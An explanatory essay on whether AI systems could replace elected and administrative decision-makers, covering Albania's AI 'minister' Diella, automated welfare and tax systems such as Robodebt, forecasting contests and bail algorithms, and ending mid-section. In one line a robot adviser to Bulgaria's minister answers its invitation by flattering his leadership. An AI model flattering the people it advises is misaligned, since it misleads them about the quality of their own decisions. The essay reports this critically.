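# Could AI systems replace elected and other human decision-makers, and how should governments use AI simulations?

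## What would it mean for an AI system to govern?

Government by AI is the use of artificial intelligence to make, or to help people make, the decisions of a state, a region or a city. The idea predates modern AI. Between 1971 and 1973 the Chilean government built Project Cybersyn, a computer network to help officials manage the national economy. More recently, developers in several countries have put chatbots forward as election candidates, and in September 2025 Albania gave an AI system the title of minister.

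In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% among Chinese respondents, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman opens *The Perfect Politician* (2024) with these figures. Respondents who said yes could have had very different things in mind, from a chatbot with a seat in parliament to a program that sets tax rates without a parliament.

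Scholars are mostly more cautious. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) states the common view that algorithms should assist political decision-makers rather than replace them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts that if AI decisions give better results, there will be heavy pressure across the economy and society to let AI decide, and commitments to human participation will survive only with legal backing. How far an AI system could replace human decision-makers depends on which part of governing it would take over.

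### Four tasks and a city budget

Suppose a city has 300 million euros to spend next year, but its departments have asked for 330 million. Somebody has to decide the city's priorities, find measures that fit the budget, apply the resulting rules to individual residents, and answer for the outcome.

Governing starts with setting aims, such as deciding whether home care for the elderly is worth more than smooth roads. An AI system could rank these aims and a city could act on the ranking, but nobody could check whether the ranking was correct. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there is no established science for deciding what goal a government should optimise for, and they doubt that a society should optimise for any single goal.

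Choosing policies is a more promising task for an AI system. Once the council has put home care first, the question becomes whether to close two libraries, raise parking charges or postpone a bridge. A system can forecast the costs and effects of each option, and the city can later compare the forecasts with what happened.

Applying rules to cases is the easiest task to automate, but it covers two kinds of work. If a council gives a tax reduction to every household below a fixed income, a computer that checks the income carries out the council's decision. If a program uses a household's past behaviour to estimate how likely the household is to be cheating, the program makes the judgement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws this distinction in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).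 A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card is applying the owner's rule, while a lettings platform that weighs up a person's rental history and payment behaviour before allowing a lease is making a decision.

Governing also involves answering to the public. Councillors explain the cuts at a meeting and answer auditors' questions, and voters can remove them from office. Accountability requires decision-makers to explain their decisions to a body that can judge and sanction them. An AI system could write the explanation and reply to ten thousand letters in an afternoon, but it would be harder to sanction. If the city cancelled the contract, the loss would fall on the supplier, and perhaps on the officials who chose the system.

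Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others, and it differs from both accountability and the quality of the decisions. A retired accountant might write a better budget than the council does, but residents would not owe any tax under it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces political legitimacy to informed consent, while allowing that good outcomes count to some extent. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an AI system has only the legitimacy it derives from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. Philosophers disagree about whether derived legitimacy could ever be enough for an AI system to govern.

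### What a language model is

Most current proposals assume that the system is a language model, an AI system that developers train to predict text. Training begins with a huge collection of web pages, books, computer code and other documents. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long series of calculations that use billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

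Given the words "The council approved the", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose it gives "budget" a probability of 0.2, and "budget" is the next word in the original text. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or about 1.6. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model continues text very well, which has required it to learn a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

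At this stage the model may respond to a question with five more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Further training turns it into something a city could use. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They have people or other models compare its answers, then adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. They give it problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics or programming problems, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They use the same methods to teach the model their own standards of conduct, including what to refuse and how to handle contested political questions.

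This affects the budget in two ways. The model has no information about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, unless somebody gives it newer documents. And how it weighs home care against roads comes partly from text that other people wrote and partly from the developer's choices, and the city's residents had little say in either. Researchers use the word alignment to mean how well what an AI system pursues matches what the people it serves want it to pursue. A model that suits its developer may still be poorly aligned with a particular city.

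A language model with access to software tools can also take actions, such as opening the accounts, running a forecast and sending a payment. Developers call such a system an agent. Much of the automation in government is far simpler and produces only a score or a yes-or-no answer.

### Five degrees of delegation

Delegation is the transfer of a power to decide, whether or not the person or body transferring it can take it back. A better system does not necessarily receive more power. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. A mediocre agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action.

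They grade agents by the role left to the user, and illustrate each level with the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A user acting as an operator does the planning, while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, and a consultant comments on its plans. An approver supplies passwords and signs off on consequential steps. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

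That scale measures how much the user does while the agent works. For a public body, a somewhat different set of five degrees is more useful, based on when a decision starts to bind people and who can still stop it.

At the lowest level, the AI system supplies information. It forecasts the city's tax income and estimates the cost of keeping each bus route. Finance staff write the budget and the council votes on it.

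A system that makes a recommendation drafts the budget itself, including library funding and parking charges. Councillors can then adopt, amend or reject the draft, and no money is spent until they vote.

At the next degree, the system's decision takes effect unless people reject it. For example, its draft budget takes effect on 1 March unless a majority of councillors votes it down within thirty days. The draft may be the same as one the system would have recommended. But if the council is busy or deadlocked, it gets the system's budget, whereas under a recommendation it would have had no new budget.

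Under decision with later review, the system acts before anyone checks its decision. For example, if a river floods in November, the system might move two million euros from road resurfacing to pumps and repairs that same night. A committee that reviews the transfer in January can forbid future transfers, but it cannot undo the spending. Later review therefore protects a city fairly well against small, repeated errors but poorly against a single large one.

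Under decision without review, no person or body has the authority to change the budget. There may still be an off switch, as at the observer level described by Feng and colleagues. The council can take back its power if it keeps that switch, but may have no lawful way to do so if it has given the switch away.

The best-known scale of automation, from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), has ten levels running from full human control to full computer control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that ranking systems on a single scale like this makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Surgical robots are a counterexample, since their automation lets surgeons cut more precisely. Similarly, a council that can use software to draft forty complete budgets overnight might have more control over its spending than one that gets a single draft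 from the finance office and a week to read it.

So it makes sense to grade AI's role in each task separately. The city could let a system decide parking permits with later review, take its recommendations on bus routes, and leave the council to rank home care against roads. No single grade would then describe how much AI governs the city.

### Where a decision aid ends

A decision aid supplies information, forecasts or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. An autonomous governor is a system whose decisions take legal effect without a person approving each one. On the scale above, the dividing line is between recommendation and default. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) similarly distinguishes government with algorithms, where planning software models a policy's effects and human planners weigh the results, from government by algorithms, where a policing platform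 itself determines where patrols go.

Legislators have had to draw this line for decisions about individual people, such as benefits, visas and fines. Those laws don't cover a city budget, but their tests work well for it too. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO asks in its draft guidance for a trained person who reviews each decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Spot checks do not meet this standard, and neither does having designed the system.

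By that test, the thirty-day default is an automated decision whenever the councillors let the deadline pass without looking at the draft. The same Act has a looser rule for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A thirty-day window is such an opportunity, so under the looser rule the default would count as human decision-making even if no councillor opened the draft. The stricter test is the better guide to who is governing because it depends on what people did rather than what they could have done.

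According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's federal directive covers systems that assist human judgement as well as systems that replace it. At the directive's two highest impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

Even a recommendation can amount to a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used the scores to decide on loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The law firm TLT explains in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". A council that adopted the system's draft unamended every year would be in much the same position as those banks, whatever its rules called the draft.

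### Three proposals

Lechterman (2025), in *Could AI replace politicians?*, sorts the ideas for AI in politics into three.

The first is an AI system in a politician's seat. Supporters of a chatbot called Alisa put it forward against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and a chatbot called SAM was also meant to run for office in New Zealand. A chatbot does not seek money or glory and never needs sleep, but it can invent facts and hackers can attack it. The institutions around it would stay as they are. In the imaginary city, an AI councillor would have one vote on the budget, and its human colleagues could outvote it. It would also have to do the rest of the job, which Lechterman describes as bargaining with colleagues, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting interest groups. Lechterman thinks a chatbot could not do this without human supervision, but that an advanced agent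 conceivably could, and better than most people.

The second proposal, from the physicist César Hidalgo, removes the politicians. Each citizen would have a personal AI agent that votes or negotiates for them using a model of their views. The agents of all the city's residents would bargain over the 300 million euros and write the budget together. Lechterman objects that the experts who design the bargaining algorithm would become the kingmakers, and that citizens would probably have to elect them.

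The third is algocracy, a political system in which algorithms, rather than people, make the binding decisions. The ruler that Lechterman imagines would read everything in digital form, from Confucius to restaurant menus. It would know what citizens prefer but would not have to obey their preferences, because it would follow its own judgement of justice and the common good. In the "data democracy" that the author Jamie Susskind has described, by contrast, a system infers what people want from their purchases, travel and searches, and policy follows those wants. In the imaginary city, the algocrat would decide the whole budget, including the choice between home care and roads.

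Lechterman notes that few authors defend algocracy outright. He uses it mainly as a thought experiment, to ask what human participation in politics is good for if a machine could reliably do better, and personally favours tools that improve human judgement. His book *Recoding Democracy* (November 2026) also rejects AI-powered direct democracy and argues for representative democracy with selective help from AI. Algocracy still needs testing alongside the other two, because a government could move a long way towards it without anyone arguing for it, by turning one recommendation after another into a default.

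## What have governments handed to AI so far?

Governments have given a few AI systems prominent titles but, so far, little power. Tax and benefit offices have handed over much more power, often to software too simple to count as AI. One such program billed more than 400,000 Australians for debts that had no legal basis.

### An assistant becomes a minister

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) runs the state's digital systems. On 19 January 2025 it added a virtual assistant to e-Albania, the website where citizens request official documents and use public services. The assistant, which the agency built with Microsoft, was called Diella, from the Albanian word for sun, and appeared as a woman in traditional dress. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions and about 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia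 e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. These figures don't measure how often its answers were right.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his new cabinet. Diella was to take all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them "100-percent corruption-free", reported Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants to see progress against corruption first. Rama argued that software has no friends and fears no reprisals. He has called Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*.

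Despite the announcement, President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers. It instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains. On 18 September, the avatar gave a three-minute address on two large screens in parliament, saying "I am not here to replace people but to help them". Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, according to Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

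Rama also narrowed the promise, saying in remarks quoted by El País that the government was not delegating the responsibility to govern or to take final decisions. He said Diella would process data and return answers quickly, which it did better than people. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, described a plan along these lines. The system would help to define what the government needed to buy, specify which companies could bid, set price limits and check the bidders' documents. A procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official.

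The announcement put Diella much higher on the five degrees of delegation than the plan with the expert did. If Diella had taken every tender decision, officials could at best have reviewed its choices afterwards. Under the plan, it would only make recommendations. The version available to citizens in October 2025 was at the lowest degree, supplying information. DW found an avatar on e-Albania that gave simple answers, and no evidence that it had any real part in decisions. The government had released no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it.

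An AI that only makes recommendations could still matter a great deal. Suppose a ministry wants new computers, and the draft tender admits only companies with ten years' experience and a workshop in Tirana. If only one company qualifies, whoever wrote the criteria has chosen the winner before any bid arrives. An expert who checks that the paperwork is in order might not notice.

### The case against the agency

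Within months of Diella's appointment, Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime placed AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspect members of the scheme of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatening to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. These details come from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, summarised in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

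By August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. In November the agency's former director still had to report to the prosecutors' office. The authorities had seized assets worth 40 million euros from several suspects. One accusation against the two agency heads is that they favoured certain companies through unlawfully drawn-up criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Diella's intended tasks included helping to write criteria for bidders.

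There is no evidence that anyone used Diella itself for fraud, and its development contract was not among the suspect tenders. This is a weak test of the system, though, because nobody has shown that it handled any tenders. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reported in September that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found Diella's role in tenders still unclear a year after its appointment. The project was still in development. An expert in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) described it as an ordinary electronic service with a face added.

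The allegations weaken Rama's argument about cousins, because the people who choose the software's data, set its criteria and control access to it still have relatives. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that in a system without integrity, AI could become a black box that centralises power and hides abuses. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, thought it was too early to assess Diella properly and wanted people to judge it on its intended job of detecting irregularities among bidders.

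### Who answers for a virtual minister?

Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the AI minister made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Thirty-nine Democratic Party members of parliament went to the Constitutional Court, arguing that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or in law.

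The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 without ruling on the merits, and published its reasons on 9 November. The contested provisions addressed one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rules, so the court held that it could not review them in the abstract. It also found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

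The court nevertheless discussed Diella's status at some length. It found that Diella is an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and so is neither a minister nor a constitutional institution, according to the Albanian news site 24 Ore in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”*. Public powers come from the constitution and the law, it said, and using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace them. Responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the official or body that legally holds the power. The court also called for a clear legal framework with human oversight, data protection and continuing institutional control.

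This answers the opposition's question about responsibility and leaves Diella with no authority of its own. If the system recommended a corrupt bidder and an official signed the contract, the official would be accountable. The court has not yet had to apply that principle to an actual tender, where the official might argue that the recommendation looked sound.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that the court should examine the merits because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the cabinet works, so the government could not dismiss it as a matter of political choice or image. The majority treated the title as having no legal effect. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026)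 reproduces a passage in which the majority concludes that the rules on a minister's eligibility do not apply to a computer program.

### Gjoni and the new tender system

Rama has continued with the project. Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports him saying that by May 2026 local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI-based procurement system, and that the World Bank had raised no objections. The next step was to build it, so at least eight months after Diella became a minister, the system did not yet exist.

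On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model in which a central body buys on behalf of state institutions (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer have to collect the same papers for every bid.

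At the same event Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would soon join Diella and focus on a range of procurement processes. He also said that, contrary to the government's initial account, the tendering process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", and anyone with concerns could follow it and check it by hand. Albeu quotes his hope that people will come to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers" once the losers can inspect every page.

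Risk analysis and document preparation belong to the two lowest degrees, information and recommendation. Manual checks could make the new system more trustworthy than the one Rama first promised, provided that losing bidders can see the criteria as well as the result. They would also need to be able to appeal without fear, given that the alleged kidnapping concerned a man who had appealed.

### Advisers and candidates

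Bulgaria gave AI a smaller role. In June 2026 Ivan Vassilev, the minister of innovation and digital transformation, started an informal advisory council made up entirely of AI systems. Its first member was a humanoid robot named Robert, which he recruited on stage at a technology conference in Sofia. The council is supposed to offer long-term analysis and raise questions that officials might miss. According to BNT's *Minister of Innovation and Digital Transformation Establishes a Council of Robots*, it has no authority to make decisions and does not replace the ministry's experts.

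The ministry hopes for advice free of political interests and institutional bias, but Robert's reply to the invitation praised the minister's leadership and told him his position was more important than ever. Still, a poor adviser with no power to decide can do only limited damage, and the minister remains answerable for how he uses the advice. The council is at the lowest two degrees, and its public launch does not show whether it has influenced any policy.

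Candidates for office have tried to hand over more. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with an avatar called AI Steve. Voters could talk to it at any hour and suggest policies. Volunteers would then score the proposals, and Endacott promised to follow the results in parliament. He received 179 votes and came last. Had he won, the AI system would have supplied information by collecting and organising opinions, while people would have chosen the policies and Endacott would have cast the votes.

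The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, with a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) that he had built on OpenAI's technology. He promised that VIC would make the decisions and he would do the parts of the job that needed a human body. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a person could run, but local officials left Miller's own name on the ballot. He won 327 votes in the August primary, about 3% of the total, and was eliminated.

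VIC would formally have made recommendations, because Miller would have signed everything. But his promise to accept them all would have made them decisions, much as German banks' reliance on SCHUFA's scores turned those scores into decisions. OpenAI cut off Miller's chatbot during the race, citing its rules on political campaigning. If he had won and used a system that depended on one supplier, that supplier could have removed the mayor's decision-maker without consulting voters.

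Neither result is good evidence of what the public thinks of AI in government. Both men were little-known independents with novelty platforms, and such candidates usually do badly whatever they propose.

### Robodebt

Delegation to software has gone furthest in administration, where governments apply rules to huge numbers of cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best-documented failure. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning.

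Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which recipients reported themselves, while the tax office held annual figures from employers. Robodebt compared the two. When they did not match and the recipient had not supplied other evidence, it divided the annual income evenly across the period of employment on record, often the whole year.

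Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. She correctly reported zero income for each of those thirteen fortnights. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her earnings come to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have had undeclared income the whole time she was on benefits and to owe much of the money back.

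Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the computer wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme also raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Recipients and welfare lawyers complained almost as soon as the scheme expanded in 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his rulings nor applied them to other recipients. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful. She had challenged it in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid.

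When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. It repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million.

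A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission criticised several former ministers, including Scott Morrison, who had gone on to become prime minister, and referred people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

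Robodebt was a case of decision with later review. Debts took effect without an official examining the person's circumstances, and the person could then appeal. Later review should be fairly good at catching small, recurring errors, but here it failed for years because each successful appeal corrected one debt and left the formula in place. A more capable AI system would not have solved the problem by itself, since fortnightly earnings cannot be worked out from an annual total. It might have flagged this, but government lawyers had already raised doubts about the scheme's legality in 2014.

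### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model, trained on past applications for childcare benefit, to give new applications a risk score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

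The model produced a recommendation, which is the second degree of delegation, and a person handled the case before the family lost any money. That person lacked the information to disagree with the model, because they could not tell whether the score reflected a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. Reviewers also defer to such systems, which is a separate problem.

Families under suspicion then faced harsh rules. If parents could not prove that they had paid their small share of the childcare costs, the administration reclaimed the entire benefit. A family with a few hundred euros missing from its records might have to return 10,000 euros for the year, and many families owed tens of thousands. The highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019.

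The model was only one way that parents were caught up in the scandal. Human investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. In 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that this had happened to hundreds of clients of one agency in Eindhoven, many of them from immigrant families. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of those parents in 2017, and over the next two years journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament uncovered the wider pattern. As in Australia, it was the victims and their allies who exposed the error, not the administration's own checks.

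A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, although Rutte returned to office after the election that March. The data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. Public prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least 30,000 euros, a total of at least 1.2 billion euros before any further damages.

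### A tax return that fills itself in

Denmark has automated a much larger set of decisions with far less trouble. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid each person, and the tax agency's computers use the reports to complete an annual return. The taxpayer receives it in March and can correct it until 1 May. If the taxpayer does nothing, the return becomes final, so the computed return is a default, the middle degree of delegation.

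Economists have tested how accurate the results are. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax agency on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The agency chose about half of them at random for thorough audits. The auditors found almost no under-reporting of income that employers and banks had already reported, but a good deal of it where people reported their own earnings, as the self-employed do.

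Like Robodebt, the Danish system applies a fixed calculation to income data from employers. But Danish income tax depends on annual income, so an annual figure is the right one to use. Taxpayers, who know their own salaries, can also check the figures before they become final. This check is less effective for errors in their favour, which they have little reason to correct.

Governments need good data and good rules for each task they automate. Denmark's tax authorities also built EFI, an automated system to collect debts owed to the state. The government shut it down in 2015 after lawyers found that it had been collecting debts that were no longer legally enforceable.

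## Would an AI government make better decisions?

With Denmark's tax computers, people still choose the policies. Some people would let AI make that choice too, because they think it would choose better policies. This argument from results has four premises: some policies are better than others by a standard that people can state; AI can find the better policies more reliably than people can; the system would pursue only that standard; and whoever decides best should decide.

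The last premise is about legitimacy. The other three are about the quality of the decisions, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on that.

### The magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Norwegian scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests its policies beat those of human experts and contain no major errors, but nobody can work out how it produces them. Sætra thinks the society should use it.

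He does not think AI is such a box. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will become better than people at finding and carrying out policies in certain areas, and says readers can treat the paper as "null and void" until it does. He also leaves the problem of bias in the training data to other authors. Nobody made the box, so nobody could have built their own interests into it.

Sætra adds conditions for AI systems that people have made. People must keep the power to set society's basic values and direction, through either a parliament with a narrower job or new forms of public participation. In the imaginary city, residents would decide that home care matters more than roads, and the AI system would work out the budget. People also need a way to take over when the system fails, as many machine-learning models did when Covid-19 changed the behaviour they had learned to predict. Finally,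 somebody has to supervise the system for bias and unintended effects.

The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity is more sceptical. In the UOC interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he criticises a "democracy of recommendations", which works much like Amazon's product suggestions and is close to Susskind's data democracy. He argues that what people want depends on what they say they want. If he is right, politics is largely a choice of aims, and a system cannot collect those aims in advance from people's shopping behaviour.

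Sætra would agree that people must choose the aims, but he is less sure that they can do so separately from choosing the measures. A resident might put home care first in a survey, then change her mind on learning that it would mean closing the library on her street. If many people work out their priorities this way, a city that votes only on values will give its AI system the wrong instructions.

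Innerarity also objects to judging governments only by their results. But he accepts that political systems must produce better ones, and he thinks the world's problems come more from ignorance than from a lack of good will. On that view, a system with more knowledge could do a lot of good.

### Income against air quality

Suppose the city is choosing between two transport policies. Policy A would raise incomes by 6 points and lower air quality by 2. Policy B would raise incomes by 2 points and air quality by 3. If w is the weight the city gives to income, and 1 − w the weight it gives to air quality, the scores are:

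Policy A: 6w − 2(1 − w) = 8w − 2

Policy B: 2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − w

At w = 0.5, B scores higher than A, by 2.5 to 2. At w = 0.6, A scores higher, by 2.8 to 2.4. The two policies tie at w = 5/9, or about 0.56. More accurate forecasts would not settle which policy to choose, because the example already assumes perfect forecasts.

The result also depends on a less visible choice, the scale used to assign points. If the city's analysts had used a scale that gave air quality twice as many points, B would win even at w = 0.6, by 3.6 to 2.

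The city could ask residents for their weights. Suppose 51% of them would set w at 0.7 and 49% would set it at 0.4. The larger group prefers A, so A would win a vote. But the average weight is 0.553, just below the point where A and B tie, so a system that used the average would choose B. Both methods use the same survey, and somebody has to decide which to use.

Some policies can be ruled out without setting any weights. A third policy that raised incomes by 1 point and air quality by 2, for example, would be worse than B on both counts. A system could search ten thousand possible budgets and discard every one that is worse than another on every count, which would save the council a lot of work without favoring one goal over another. None of the remaining budgets is better than the others until somebody sets the weights.

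### Forecasting contests

The city needs to know what each policy would do, whatever weights it uses. Forecasting contests are one of the best tests of this kind of knowledge because the answers don't exist yet when contestants predict them.

Contestants on Metaculus, a forecasting website, give probabilities on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter, and are scored once the outcome is known. In September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

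Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reported that they scored −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives their next score as −0.26. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

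The best individual human forecasters still have a small edge over the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July using a separate test, but it had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024.

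Politicians are not elected for their forecasting skill, so an AI system that can match ten professional forecasters is probably better than most cabinets at predicting events over the next few months.

But governments mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen to crime if the city cuts its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse than the best human forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

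Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a council. Suppose a system correctly predicts that shops will be more likely to fail in districts where the city closes a library. The city may be closing libraries in districts that are already losing residents, where the shops would have failed anyway. The council needs to know what the closure itself would change. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because unlike in a real city, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

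Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for a contest but may be less useful to a government that wants to know whether an unusual policy would work.

### Judges and bail

The most thorough comparisons of algorithms with public officials concern bail. A US judge must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends heavily on predicting whether the defendant will return to court or commit another crime.

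Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on records from New York City. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They began with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was on record. The algorithm then chose more people from this group to jail, until the total matched the number a stricter judge would jail.

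Strict judges picked their extra detainees from across the range of risk. By jailing the riskiest first, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, with fewer than half as many extra detainees. Judges also released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released failed to appear. In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

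Later work on New York reached a similar conclusion. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

Other algorithms have done worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that human predictions are sometimes as accurate as those of algorithms and sometimes less accurate. In one comparison it describes, the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that many American courts use, made more errors than judges did alone. The score recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended.

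*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) tested Llama 3, a language model from Meta, by giving it the inputs to that score and asking it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was less accurate than the judge and more often required bail unnecessarily. It is far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform. The result is still a reason for a city to test a system on the actual task, because a general language model is quite different from a program trained on hundreds of thousands of bail cases.

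People may also want more from a court than accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual judgement is most valuable when morally relevant facts are missing from the data. A judge might knowingly accept a higher risk to keep a single mother with her children, and a comparison that counts only missed hearings would treat this as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise warn that anyone using such a tool has to specify which outcomes count.

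Judges may take less into account than people assume, though. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites Dhami and Ayton's study of UK bail decisions, in which simple decision trees using only a few cues accurately reproduced the decisions. If judges already follow a crude rule, a better rule could improve their decisions.

### Tasks without an answer key

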